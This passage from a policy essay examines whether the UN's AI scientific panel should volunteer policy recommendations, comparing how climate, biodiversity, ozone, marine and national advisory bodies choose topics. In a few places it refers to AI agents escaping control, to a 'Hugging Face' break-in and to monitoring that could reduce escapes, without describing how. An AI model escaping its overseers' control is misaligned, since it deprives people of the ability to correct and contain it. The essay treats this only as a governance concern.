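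Others argue that a panel should volunteer recommendations because AI develops quickly. Governments can ask only about developments they have noticed, and AI may have moved on before they have framed a question and received an answer. This shows that a panel should be free to speak unasked, but warnings alone would be enough. This argument supports recommendations only if governments would not have time to work out a response after a warning. The Advisory Body came close to saying so when it argued that AI systems are so fast and opaque that governments may respond too late if they wait for a threat to appear. However, it concluded that the world needed continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue, and it left any decision to governments.

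Experts can fall behind too. Bengio warned in July that AI's capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, CADE reported. A May 2024 survey for the Advisory Body illustrates the problem. It asked 348 experts from 68 countries how worried they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would grow over the next 18 months. Both respondents from the UN's Western group and everyone else were least worried about unintended actions by autonomous AI systems and unintended interactions among several systems.

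Both kinds of harm featured in the Hugging Face episode two years later. The episode fell outside the survey's 18-month period, so it doesn't show that the experts were wrong. But a panel that had based its recommendations on their priorities would have given governments little reason to prepare for it.

### The duty to warn and what it requires

The moral argument for recommending has five premises:

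1. A person who can make a serious harm to others much less likely, at little cost, ought to do so.
2. Some panel members foresee a serious harm from AI.
3. They know of a measure that would reduce it.
4. Governments are more likely to take that measure if the panel recommends it than if the panel only warns.
5. Recommending it costs little.

If all five premises are true, the panel ought to recommend the measure whether or not a government has asked. Few people would dispute the first. In Pielke's example of the auditorium and the tornado, someone who knew where the shelter was but announced only the tornado would have behaved badly.

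The Supreme Court of California took a similar step in the *Tarasoff* case, about a patient who told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and later did. In 1974 the court held that therapists in this position have a duty to warn. In 1976, after rehearing the case, it replaced that duty with a broader one, to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A warning may be enough, but sometimes the therapist has to do more.

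A panel that warns about AI differs from the therapist because most measures against AI risks impose burdens, such as slower economic growth, on people who disagree about whether to accept them. The therapist could call the police without settling any such dispute. The third premise is also often doubtful, because few measures have been tested. But a measure can satisfy it without being perfect. If better monitoring would halve the number of escapes, an expert who knows this can give useful advice.

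Opponents mainly reject the fifth premise. They think that if the panel makes a recommendation, governments could lose trust in it and not listen to its next warning. If opponents are right, a duty to prevent harm might even require the panel to withhold its recommendations.

### What recommendations could cost

Recommendations require larger value judgements than warnings do, and no study can settle those judgements. Governments that disagree with them may reject the findings along with the recommendation, because disputing the evidence can be easier than defending an unpopular choice.

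In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Brown and Havstad see the underlying difficulty as a trade-off between authority and autonomy, because a public institution such as science cannot expect to maximize both. The UN panel has unusual autonomy, since it chooses the subjects of its briefs and needs no UN approval for its findings. If it also told governments what to do, they would have a stronger reason to demand control over its membership and reports, and it could lose the freedom that lets it volunteer warnings.

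A panel that avoids recommendations is not guaranteed acceptance or influence either. The United States voted against the AI panel's members even though the panel could not recommend anything. Bremer and Wagner write in *A Model at its Limits* that the climate panel, which also avoids prescribing policy, arguably faces an identity crisis because many people inside and outside it perceive a "persistent disconnect". Describing without recommending can therefore leave people dissatisfied, though recommendations might not have satisfied them either.

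The UN panel can make recommendations even though its forty members cannot weigh the interests of every country, but those recommendations should be modest, perhaps with different advice for different circumstances. The members come from 33 countries, according to Ressa, so about 160 member states have no national on the panel. A rule that suits South Korea may be useless to a country with no AI companies. The Advisory Body also drew its members from 33 countries, and it made recommendations for the whole world.

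While governments were negotiating the panel's mandate, the digital rights organisation Access Now (2025) opposed recommendations. It wanted the panel only to collect and consolidate scientific evidence, without aiming for consensus, and it wanted the Global Dialogue to make no policy recommendations. If governments had followed this advice, neither of the UN's two new bodies could have answered the G77's request.

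However, Access Now asked the panel to go beyond description and carry out human rights impact assessments, which compare the effects of AI with standards that governments have adopted. A finding that AI violates the right to privacy strongly implies that somebody should stop the violation. Governments have already committed themselves to that right, so the panel would not be inventing the value behind the finding.

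### One measure, advised in four ways

Conditional recommendations also take their aims from governments. The UN panel arguably makes them already. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the panel concluded in July that governing AI under uncertainty will require stronger public institutions and sustained investment in scientific capacity. This implies that if a government wants to govern AI, it will need both.

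The earlier example of incident reporting showed how the word "best" can hide a judgement about costs. Advisers can avoid this by stating what each option costs. Suppose a country has 200 serious AI incidents a year (the figures here are invented). Under voluntary reporting, companies report 40 of them, at a total cost of $1 million. If the government required companies to report confidentially to a regulator, they would report 140, at a cost of $8 million.

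Let *w* be the amount the government would pay to learn of one more incident. Compulsory reporting is the better choice if its benefits minus its costs are greater:

140*w* − $8 million > 40*w* − $1 million, which means *w* > $70,000

| Kind of advice | What the panel would write | What a government could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Companies report 40 of 200 serious incidents | The count |
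| Option | Governments could make reporting compulsory, as many do in aviation | Whether aviation is a good comparison |
| Conditional recommendation | If one more report is worth over $70,000 to you, make reporting compulsory | The estimates of reports and costs |
| Recommendation | Make reporting compulsory | Whether the extra reports are worth the money |

A government with urgent needs elsewhere might set *w* at $20,000 and leave reporting voluntary. Another that fears the next break-in might set it at $1 million. Both could accept the conditional recommendation, but the first would have to reject the unconditional one. The advisers still make judgements, such as which incidents count as serious, but they leave the largest one to the government.

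### Mapping several policies

In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) ask how scientific assessments can be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Conditional recommendations of this kind would not satisfy them, because they object to treating a government's aim as fixed. Once people learn what a measure does in practice, they may have good reason to change the aim as well as the measure.

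Their example is a government that wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. Its policies lead to heavy use of bioenergy, meaning fuel from crops and other plant material. Growing the crops changes how people use land, which could raise emissions and food prices. The government now has to consider food security, which was not among its original aims, and might even revise the 2°C goal.

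Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want researchers to act as mapmakers. Researchers and the people affected first define the problem, including any disagreement about what it is. The researchers then describe several "policy pathways", each combining aims with measures, and set out the side effects, uncertainties and value judgements of each. Governments choose after a public debate. Later, researchers examine what the chosen policy did, and the next assessment starts from their findings. This approach would suit a panel of 40 people with different politics, because they would have to agree only on whether the description of each pathway is sound, not on which pathway is best.

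A map for incident reporting might add a third pathway, in which the regulator publishes the reports. The figures are again invented.

| Pathway | Incidents reported, out of 200 | Yearly cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 40 | $1 million | Companies decide what the regulator sees |
| Compulsory and confidential | 140 | $8 million | The public cannot check whether the regulator acts |
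| Compulsory and published | 120, because companies play down borderline cases | $8 million | The public can check, but attackers can copy the methods |

A minister who at first wanted as many reports as possible would choose the confidential system. After reading about the side effects, she might decide that she would rather have fewer successful attacks, or a regulator that the public can hold to account. She would not have reconsidered if she had read only the $70,000 rule.

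On a related question, the Advisory Body recommended that governments use the Dialogue to "share voluntarily" any major AI incidents that their agencies had struggled to handle. By specifying that sharing be voluntary, it made a choice that a map of pathways would have left open.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that whoever selects the pathways has power, and they quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". As in the agenda-setter model, experts can steer readers by leaving a moderate option off the map. Their method protects governments' choices best when policymakers and other affected people help select the pathways, as they propose. A panel that volunteers advice would therefore have to consult governments before publishing, even if it had chosen the subject alone.

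Edenhofer and Kowarsch also call the work "immense and time-consuming", and expect some governments to resist any evaluation of their policies. The UN panel's part-time members are only allowed to synthesise existing research, and there are few studies of how AI policies have worked, so many entries on their map would be rough estimates. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think that even rough estimates help, as early maps of Africa did, but a government could mistake an estimate for a measurement unless the panel labelled it.

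The mandate probably allows maps of this kind, since they inform a choice but leave it to governments. They would give the G77 much of what it asked for, including the costs and drawbacks of particular measures, but would not include advice on which measure a small ministry should choose.

### Members who recommend policies in their own name

Members can also make recommendations personally instead of in the panel's reports. Both co-chairs had done so before they joined the panel. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In September 2025 Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the General Assembly. The call, which Bengio also signed, urged governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026.

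Members can largely meet the moral argument by speaking personally, because a duty to prevent harm falls on people, and they can fulfil it without the panel's name. This is less useful to governments that lack advisers, because an official who hears a proposal from one famous scientist doesn't know whether the other 39 members would support it.

Audiences may also struggle to tell the two roles apart. At the June exchange, Ressa said "let me speak for myself on this" before describing the present as an "information Armageddon". Within a few sentences she was again using "we" to mean the panel. Later she spoke "not just as a member of the panel but also as a victim" of online abuse and legal harassment, and urged governments to have the courage to act on the facts the panel would give them. She was open about the change of role, but a listener could not easily tell where the personal appeal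 ended. The automatic transcript labels all her remarks with her title as co-chair.

The official terms add to the confusion. Members serve "in their personal capacity", but this doesn't mean everything they say is only their own opinion. Neither the resolution nor the *FAQ* from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a rule on when members may promote their own policies. The panel could ask members to leave out their panel title when they do, and to avoid proposing policies on a brief's subject in the weeks around its publication.

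Even under such rules, some members would have more influence than others. Journalists and ministers are more likely to listen to a Turing Award winner or a Nobel laureate than to a little-known colleague. If the panel makes no recommendations but its members do, governments will mostly hear those of its two co-chairs. A recommendation from the whole panel would at least need the support of many of the other 38 members.

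## How other international scientific assessments choose their topics

Governments commissioned international scientific assessments for decades before the UN created its AI panel, and they have more control over the topics of most of these assessments than over the AI panel's. The IPCC, which assesses climate research, and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, belong to their member governments, which decide on every report. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has its own assessment panels. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), founded in 1902, advises governments around the North Atlantic on fishing and pollution. In June 2025, governments set up the newest body, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution.

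| Body | Who picks the subject | May it volunteer a subject? | May it recommend? | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Member governments | Governments can start a report without an outside request, but authors can't | No | Governments, line by line for summaries |
| IPBES | Member governments, after experts rank the proposals | Scientists can suggest subjects, but governments decide | No | Governments, line by line for summaries |
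| Montreal Protocol panels | The treaty's parties, through a fixed schedule and special requests | They can tell the parties about new findings | Not on policy, though the technology panel may make technical recommendations on request | The experts, after peer review |
| ICES | The client, or ICES itself for its "Viewpoints" | Yes | Yes | A committee of scientists whom governments appoint |
| Chemicals panel | Member governments | It looks for new issues, but governments decide what to assess | It may propose options | Member governments |

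The UN AI panel picks the subjects of its briefs and can publish them without any government's approval. ICES can also choose a subject, but government-appointed scientists approve the text. The parties to the Montreal Protocol set most of the subjects for the ozone scientists, who control their own text.

### How governments control the climate panel's reports

At the IPCC, the word "panel" refers to the member governments meeting in session rather than the scientists who write the reports, who are called authors.

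Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), each report should start with a scoping meeting to draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected bureau nominate the participants. The member governments then decide whether to produce the report and, if so, agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Experts have their best chance to influence the subject at the scoping meeting, because the finished report must follow the work plan that governments approved. An author who finds an urgent danger outside that plan can write about it in a journal but cannot start a new IPCC report.

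The IPCC can start work without an outside request. Its shorter technical papers, which draw on material in its existing reports, can begin with a formal request from the parties to the UN climate convention or with a decision by the IPCC's own members. Governments choose the subject in both cases, so the authors are still giving advice they were asked for.

Governments also control the wording of each report's Summary for Policymakers, the part that most officials read. They discuss and approve it line by line, consulting the lead authors to keep it consistent with the full report. The much longer chapters need only "acceptance", which means that governments consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated each sentence. The authors remain responsible for what the chapters say.

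The difference matters when a finding is awkward for governments. In Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures showing emissions growth by country income group from the summary on cutting emissions. The figures stayed in the underlying report, so ministers were less likely to see them but they were still published.

Governments that control an assessment's outlines and schedules can delay a topic before there are any findings to remove. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that in late 2025 governments again failed to agree on a timeline for the IPCC's current round of reports and approved only a measure to let work continue in 2026. They were also still discussing the scope of a report on methods for carbon dioxide removal and carbon capture, after failing to agree at an earlier session. Governments on both sides of the timeline dispute said they wanted more inclusive participation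 by developing countries, so it would be unfair to blame the delay on hostility to climate science. But getting nearly 200 governments to agree on which questions to assess can take years.

### The 1.5 °C report, from invitation to dispute

Governments can also ask for a subject that scientists have neglected. When the parties to the climate convention adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, they invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5 °C of global warming and the related emissions paths, according to the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*. Small island states, which rising seas threaten most directly, had campaigned for the 1.5 °C target, but none of the IPCC's regular assessments had focused on it.

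Most countries belong to both the convention and the IPCC, so nearly the same governments sent and received the invitation. As IPCC members, they accepted it in April 2016 and agreed on an outline that October. In their decision, published by the IPCC, they noted that the report responds to the convention's invitation, but they also widened the subject by placing it in the context of sustainable development and efforts to eradicate poverty, neither of which the invitation had mentioned.

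Governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming in South Korea in October 2018. Its best-known finding was that in scenarios that keep warming to 1.5 °C, or exceed it only slightly, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. This shows what the target involves without recommending that governments adopt it, which most had already done in Paris.

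Two months later, at the convention's meeting in Katowice, Poland, delegates argued over whether to "welcome" the report or "note" it. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed "welcome", according to REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), which reproduces their statements. A State Department spokesman told reporters that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*. Yet the United States and Saudi Arabia had dropped their objections to the summary in October.

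The American delegate argued that approving the summary had not meant endorsing its findings. The IPCC's procedures give this some support, since approval means that a summary is consistent with the full report. A government can therefore approve a summary line by line, agreeing that scientists have summarised the research correctly, without accepting what the research shows.

In the end, the parties welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited one another to use its information. Governments had chosen the report's subject, deadline and outline and had approved its summary, but the four governments still resisted it, which shows that governments can request a report together without all of them liking the findings.

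The invitation probably still helped the report. The other governments could simply reply to the four that the convention had asked for it, and the final decision recalled the invitation. It also narrowed the dispute to which verb the decision should use. If the scientists had picked the subject themselves, opponents could have complained about overreach as well as about the findings.

### How IPBES ranks what it is asked

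The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has a more elaborate formal procedure for putting questions to its experts. Its members adopted it at their first meeting, in January 2013.

IPBES handles proposals differently depending on who sends them (IPBES, 2013). Governments and biodiversity treaty bodies submit "requests". Everyone else, including UN agencies, scientific organisations, charities, Indigenous peoples and private companies, submits "inputs and suggestions". States may also send joint requests through their regional groups. Before the second round, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) told their scientific advisory body to draw up a list of requests, according to a CBD draft.

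The 2018 round went through four steps:

1. IPBES called for proposals on a standard form, with a deadline of 30 September 2018.
2. Its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, together with a bureau elected by the members, ranked the proposals. The criteria included how urgent the problem was, whether someone else had already done the work, and whether enough scientific literature existed.
3. They wrote a report on the ranking, and the leading themes became the basis of a draft work programme.
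4. The Plenary, in which every member government sits, considered the draft in Paris between 29 April and 4 May 2019.

The Plenary chose three priority topics: how biodiversity relates to goals such as food, water and health; what causes biodiversity loss and how societies could change to stop it; and how businesses depend on nature and affect it. Governments approved the first two resulting assessments in December 2024, more than six years after the deadline for proposals. The earlier round, in 2013, had led to eight assessments by 2019: four regional, one global, two thematic and one on methods.

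This procedure partly addresses the complaint that unelected experts choose the agenda. The experts rank the proposals, which gives them considerable influence because busy delegates are likely to start from the top of the list. But they have to apply criteria that governments wrote, and governments can reject their ranking. A charity or a group of scientists can also propose a subject that no minister wants to raise, though governments still have to take it up.

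The procedure is a poor way to raise an alarm. In 2019 the Plenary opened another round, for which a call reproduced by NF-POGO Alumni gives a deadline of 1 January 2023. Someone who discovered a danger just after the 2018 deadline would have waited more than four years for the next deadline. The criteria include urgency, but they can only give an urgent subject priority over other proposals within a slow process.

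### The ozone panels and the return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol's advisers get their topics through two formal routes. The treaty requires its parties to review their controls on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, using assessments from expert panels, so the panels report on a fixed schedule. Between these reports, the parties can adopt a decision asking the panels about a specific subject. In September 2025, the Scientific Assessment Panel responded to such a request about emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

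The terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel allow it to make technical recommendations when the parties specifically ask for them, but not to recommend policy. The UN AI panel's mandate has no such provision, so governments cannot authorize it to make recommendations simply by asking for them.

Neither route covers an unexpected discovery. Manufacturers once widely used the chemical CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and the parties had agreed to end its production by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production, so someone was probably making the chemical illegally.

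The parties held a working meeting in Vienna that July. The Scientific Assessment Panel had found that the rate at which CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere had halved since 2013, according to IISD, which covers environmental negotiations. Governments agreed to start looking for the source. In November they expressed "serious concern" in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* and asked the panel for a report to supplement its regular four-yearly assessment.

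The panel's co-chairs presented an interim report in 2019, and Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) published the full one, *Report on Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*. Meanwhile, others had been tracking down the source. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2021), a campaign group, says its investigators had exposed massive illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers in China. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase in emissions to eastern China, where the authorities had begun a crackdown.

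This may have worked, since studies published in early 2021 found that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The EIA also reported that CFC-11 was declining again, but cautioned that nobody knew the exact scale of the illegal emissions or how much of it remained in old foam.

This is among the best examples of an unrequested finding leading to action, but it is less helpful to a panel that wants to choose its own subjects, because the researchers made the discovery through routine monitoring and published it in a journal. The panel told governments about it, but the discovery did not depend on the panel having an own-initiative power, a written right to advise on subjects of its choice. A government that wanted panels to wait for questions could accept everything that happened here, as long as scientists elsewhere remained free to publish.

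Emissions had dropped before the panel finished the report that the parties had requested, so the report can't have caused the drop. Publicity, detective work and Chinese enforcement are more likely causes. The formal requests had more effect on what came afterwards. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, the parties turned to weaknesses in how they enforced the treaty, and they later adopted several decisions on monitoring the atmosphere. Progress on monitoring was slow, and in 2025 officials were still assessing sites for new stations and refining the costs, according to a meeting document from the Ozone Secretariat.

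### How the marine council volunteers advice

ICES comes closest to what the UN AI panel does, because it mostly answers questions but sometimes raises a subject itself. Its clients include the European Commission, Britain, Norway and Iceland. ICES's *Advisory process* describes how ICES first clarifies the scope of a request with the client. Researchers then analyse the data, scientists with no stake in the matter review the work, and an advisory committee agrees on the text. Each member country's government appoints scientists to that committee.

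Scientific advice can omit important matters that the client did not ask about. ClientEarth's *Joint letter to Commissioner on ICES scientific advice on fishing opportunities*, from a group of environmental organisations, quotes ICES's agreement with the EU. The agreement acknowledges that protecting habitats and food webs may require limits on fishing. ICES may advise on how such limits would affect the catch "if requested", but it will not include them in its standard advice on how much fish to catch. A minister who reads only the standard advice could easily assume that it covers all the environmental considerations.

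Others have therefore sought a say in how questions are worded. The Pelagic Advisory Council's *Joint AC Advice on Stakeholder Engagement in ICES Advice request formulation* (2024) argues for involving the bodies that represent fishing fleets and other interests. This would broaden the questions, but it would also give an industry more influence over what scientists study about it.

ICES publishes advice that nobody requested under a separate name, Viewpoints, so readers can tell that ICES chose the subject. ICES (2019) described Viewpoints as "unsolicited advice" when it launched the first one, on plants and animals that travel on ships' hulls and invade new waters. ICES expert groups first write a background report. Outside scientists review the report, a drafting group turns it into advice, and the same committee that approves requested advice signs it off. This procedure gives readers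 the same assurance about quality as they have with requested advice.

Bella Galil, who co-edited the background report, said that scientists notice changes "often before it is known that advice is needed". ICES also hoped the Viewpoints would prompt authorities to request advice on topics they did not normally ask about. The timing was good because the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, was due to review its guidelines on the subject that year.

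#### From a warning about ships to a ban

The second case shows how far unrequested advice can go. In 2020 the IMO tightened its limits on sulphur in ships' fuel. Ships could comply by burning cleaner fuel or installing a scrubber, which washes sulphur out of the exhaust. More than 4,000 ships had chosen scrubbers, and most of these pumped the dirty water straight into the sea.

ICES's *Scrubber discharge water from ships* (2020) warned that the discharge contained heavy metals and other toxic substances, and that even a 1% concentration harmed tiny marine animals within days or weeks. Fewer than 2% of ships in the Baltic had scrubbers in 2018, but their scrubber water contained 10 to 100 times as much metal and oil-derived pollution as all the Baltic fleet's other liquid waste.

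Besides giving the warning, ICES called for a rapid and complete switch to cleaner fuel. Until ships made that switch, it wanted them to avoid discharging the water at sea. If that was also impossible, it wanted governments to ban discharges in sensitive areas and set strict limits elsewhere. The advisers chose this subject themselves and recommended policies on it, with fallbacks in case governments rejected the stronger measures.

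The evidence was less exact than the advice. Estimates of how much scrubber water ships discharged into the Baltic and North Seas ranged from 210 million to 4,500 million tonnes a year. For nickel, the range was 1 to 331 tonnes. ICES published these ranges, and a harm can be worth preventing even at the low end. But it didn't estimate what cleaner fuel would cost shipowners, who had bought scrubbers to avoid that cost. A government might accept every finding and still want that estimate.

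The IMO first responded that the background report "provides helpful input", according to ICES, which planned to present the Viewpoint there in 2021. Denmark, Finland and Sweden went further and banned discharges from the most common type of scrubber within 12 nautical miles of their coasts from 1 July 2025. A few days before that ban took effect, the governments that cooperate to protect the north-east Atlantic agreed to ban these discharges in ports and internal waters by July 2027.

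ICES's *From viewpoint to policy* (2025) says the Baltic bans are "directly linked" to the leadership of its shipping group, but ICES has an obvious interest in saying so. The article also describes five years of further studies by members of the group, and governments may have acted on these rather than on the recommendations. The case still shows that a body can volunteer recommendations on a subject with powerful commercial interests without its clients abandoning it or stopping it from doing so again. ICES's *Advisory Plan* (2025) lists more Viewpoints among its priorities for 2025 and 2026.

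In the same plan, ICES promises to explain advice "without advocating for its implementation". That is hard to reconcile with a call for a complete change of fuel, unless ICES means that it will make a recommendation once and not campaign for it. ICES is clearer about some of its other work. Its *Technical Guidelines* (2023) define a "technical service" as scientific information that carries no new recommendation from ICES. *Roles for advisory science* (Linke, Nielsen and Ramirez-Monsalve, 2023) likewise finds that ICES takes on different roles in different settings.

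*Navigating the stormy seas of building 'trust' as a boundary organisation* (Cvitanovic, Shellock and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with organisations that request advice from ICES. These organisations trusted ICES less when its advice went beyond the original remit. A separate, labelled paper may annoy clients less than an unwanted opinion inside the answer to their question, but the published summary of the interviews does not compare the two.

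### Horizon scanning at the chemicals panel

Governments gave the new chemicals panel a horizon-scanning function, which drafters dropped from the AI panel's resolution. In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly decided to set up a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, and listed horizon scanning first among its functions. The panel was to identify issues relevant to policymakers and, where possible, propose evidence-based options for dealing with them. Negotiators kept this function when they established the panel in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in June 2025.

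Unlike the AI panel, the chemicals panel therefore has a duty to look for problems. If a dangerous chemical spreads unnoticed, governments can ask why the panel missed it in its scan. The scanning function also covers policy options, so the panel could describe substitutes for a chemical or ways to restrict it.

The chemicals panel can scan for issues, but a plenary of governments runs it and adopts its work programme, as at the IPCC and IPBES. A scan could raise a subject that some governments would rather avoid, and they would then have to reject it in front of the others. That is an advantage over a system in which nobody raises the subject. How well it works will depend on whether the panel publishes the results of its scan before the plenary decides, and the panel is too new to have much of a record.

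### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The older bodies work on problems that change slowly. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that a full IPCC cycle takes six or seven years and an IPBES assessment takes about three. He adds that the long cycles allow for extensive review. The IPCC's two main rounds of review normally take 16 weeks, not counting the time authors need to revise the drafts.

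| Subject | Governments asked | They received an answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C of warming | December 2015 | October 2018 | 2 years 10 months |
| CFC-11 emissions | November 2018 | 2019 (interim), 2021 (full) | Under a year for the interim report, over two years for the full one |
| IPBES's second round | Proposals due September 2018 | December 2024 (first two assessments) | 6 years 3 months |

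The UN AI panel wrote its first brief in about two months. On the IPBES timetable, a panel asked about AI agents in September 2018, before the release of GPT-2, would have answered in December 2024. Governments can borrow the idea of a request channel from these bodies, but an AI panel would have to answer faster. The fastest answer in the table, the interim report on CFC-11, came from scientists who already had years of measurements and a standing panel to present them.

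The ozone and climate bodies also each have a treaty whose members use their findings. When the news about CFC-11 arrived, governments had already promised to stop producing it and had a regular meeting where they could address a breach. Nobody had to recommend that they act, because the treaty had already settled whether production was acceptable and the finding implied that someone was breaking the rules. No comparable treaty on AI sets a limit that an escaped agent would violate, so a finding about AI without a recommendation leaves governments with more to decide than the CFC-11 finding did.

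Without a treaty body that knows what it needs to ask, important questions about AI may go unasked, so a panel has more reason to raise subjects itself. But without agreed goals, a panel that recommends measures has to rely more on its own values. ICES could at least point out that the shipping rules were meant to reduce pollution, not move it from the air to the sea.

Finally, outsiders can check most of the evidence on the climate, the ozone layer and the sea. IPCC authors work mainly from published literature and must make any unpublished source available to reviewers. Researchers in South Korea and Japan could detect CFC-11 from Chinese factories without information from the factories. Outsiders can't detect an AI company's internal tests this way, and a right to choose subjects is worth less when companies decide which facts to release. The UN panel could write about the Hugging Face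 break-in because others had made the facts public, but it can't volunteer a warning about an incident its members never hear about.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), written before the UN had settled on how to organise such assessments, proposes dividing the work between two organisations. Its co-authors include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chair of the EU panel. As *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* summarises the proposal, the UN would bring governments together to build consensus on broad policy questions, even if that took longer. Another organisation, relying on academic experts, would report more often on extreme risks from powerful AI systems and feed its results into the UN's work.

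The International AI Safety Report already does something like the second job, warning quickly about extreme risks, and the UN panel did part of it when it devoted its first brief to one such risk. Splitting the work between a slow process and a fast one would let governments control the questions in the slow process without delaying warnings from the fast one. Someone would still have to decide which risks count as extreme, and the scientists in the faster body would be the obvious choice.

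## National and European advisers who may speak without being asked

ICES and the ozone panels volunteer too little advice to compare with the advice they give on request. Some national and European bodies produce both kinds using the same experts and review procedures, which makes the effect of a request easier to see.

The Health Council of the Netherlands, Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) may all give advice on their own initiative. The European Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors may only suggest that the Commission ask them a question.

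### What each mandate allows

The British drugs council has the strongest mandate of the four because it has a duty to speak up as well as the freedom to do so. Section 1 of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, *The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*, requires the council to keep drug misuse under review and to advise ministers "where either the Council consider it expedient" or ministers consult it. Its advice covers "measures", so it may recommend a policy, such as moving a drug into a stricter legal class. A further subsection, reproduced in vLex's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971* (1971), requires the council to consider anything about drug misuse that ministers refer to it, so ministers can add subjects to its work but cannot remove any.

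A request can also lead to advice that ministers did not clearly ask for. In January 2006 the Home Secretary asked the council to look at sexual assaults in which the attacker drugs the victim. According to the ACMD's *Annual report 2006-2007*, the members decided during this work that two chemicals, GBL and 1,4-butanediol, needed a much fuller assessment, including of whether the Act should control them. The government brought both under the Act in December 2009.

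EFSA assesses risks in food, and the EU institutions and national governments decide what to do about them. They can ask EFSA for opinions, and it can also start work itself. The agency calls this "self-tasking" in its description on a directory site, *European Food Safety Authority*, and uses it particularly to examine emerging issues and new hazards. Like the UN panel, EFSA can choose a subject but does not choose the policy.

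The Chief Scientific Advisors, a group of up to seven, need the European Commission's agreement to advise on an issue. Under the *Commission Decision on the setting up of the High Level Group* (2015), since amended twice, the research commissioner formulates each request. The group's chair "may advise the Commission to consult the group" on an issue, but the decision gives the group no right to proceed if the Commission declines. One of the group's tasks is to help the Commission identify where it needs advice, so the advisers can influence the agenda as long as the Commission is willing to listen.

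Dutch law allows advisory bodies in general to advise a minister "uit eigen beweging" (of their own accord), under Article 18 of the Framework Act on Advisory Bodies, as quoted in the Eerste Kamer's *Kaderwet adviescolleges*. A body must immediately tell the minister and both houses of parliament that it intends to do so, but this gives the minister no veto. According to a document on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, the power is mainly for developments that ministers and parliament do not yet sufficiently recognise. The same law lets either house request advice directly, so members of parliament can ask about a subject the minister would rather avoid.

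### How often the Dutch Health Council volunteers advice

The Dutch Health Council (Gezondheidsraad), founded in 1902, advises the government and parliament on the science of public health. Its annual report, *De feiten op tafel* (2026), has unusually clear figures on how much of its advice it gave without being asked.

| Year | Reports | Of which Covid-related | Unrequested | Unrequested share of all reports | Share without the Covid reports |
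|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 56 | 36 | 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2022 | 31 | 11 | 2 | 6% | 10% |
| 2023 | 23 | Not listed separately | 3 | 13% | – |
| 2024 | 19 | Not listed separately | 5 | 26% | – |
| 2025 | 21 | Not listed separately | 3 | 14% | – |

Over the five years, the council volunteered 14 of its 150 reports, or about 9%. The share was low in 2021 partly because the council wrote many reports about Covid, but excluding those reports, it was still only 5%. In its strategy for 2024 to 2030, the Gezondheidsraad (2024) expects to volunteer an average of about two reports a year but sets no quota. A subject qualifies if it is very important and deserves attention in health policy. The council regards the freedom to volunteer reports as a way to protect its independence.

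The council plans even fewer unrequested reports than it publishes. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Work programme 2025* (2024) marks two of 30 topics as unsolicited: climate change and health, and the use of disinfectants. The Gezondheidsraad's *Werkprogramma 2026* (2025) marks only one of 32, climate change again. The council also announced two "explorations", of young people's mental health and healthy eating, to find out whether a council report would be useful. Checking this before volunteering advice makes a body less likely to spend a year on a question of little interest to anyone.

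These figures don't count unrequested advice given inside requested reports. The council may add points that the ministry did not ask about, and it intends to do so more often, especially on health inequalities and climate change. ICES lost some of its clients' trust by adding such points, and the Dutch council could too.

The council usually issues warnings, for example about environmental health or medical ethics, without being asked. But when the health ministry asked for advice on goat farms, the council went well beyond a warning. In 2025 it found that people living near goat farms have a considerably higher risk of pneumonia, and it recommended minimum distances between homes and new goat farms. Ministries also request advice on some of the most contested subjects in Dutch politics. After two parliamentary motions, the health ministry asked the council to review the effects of puberty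 blockers and hormone treatment on young people.

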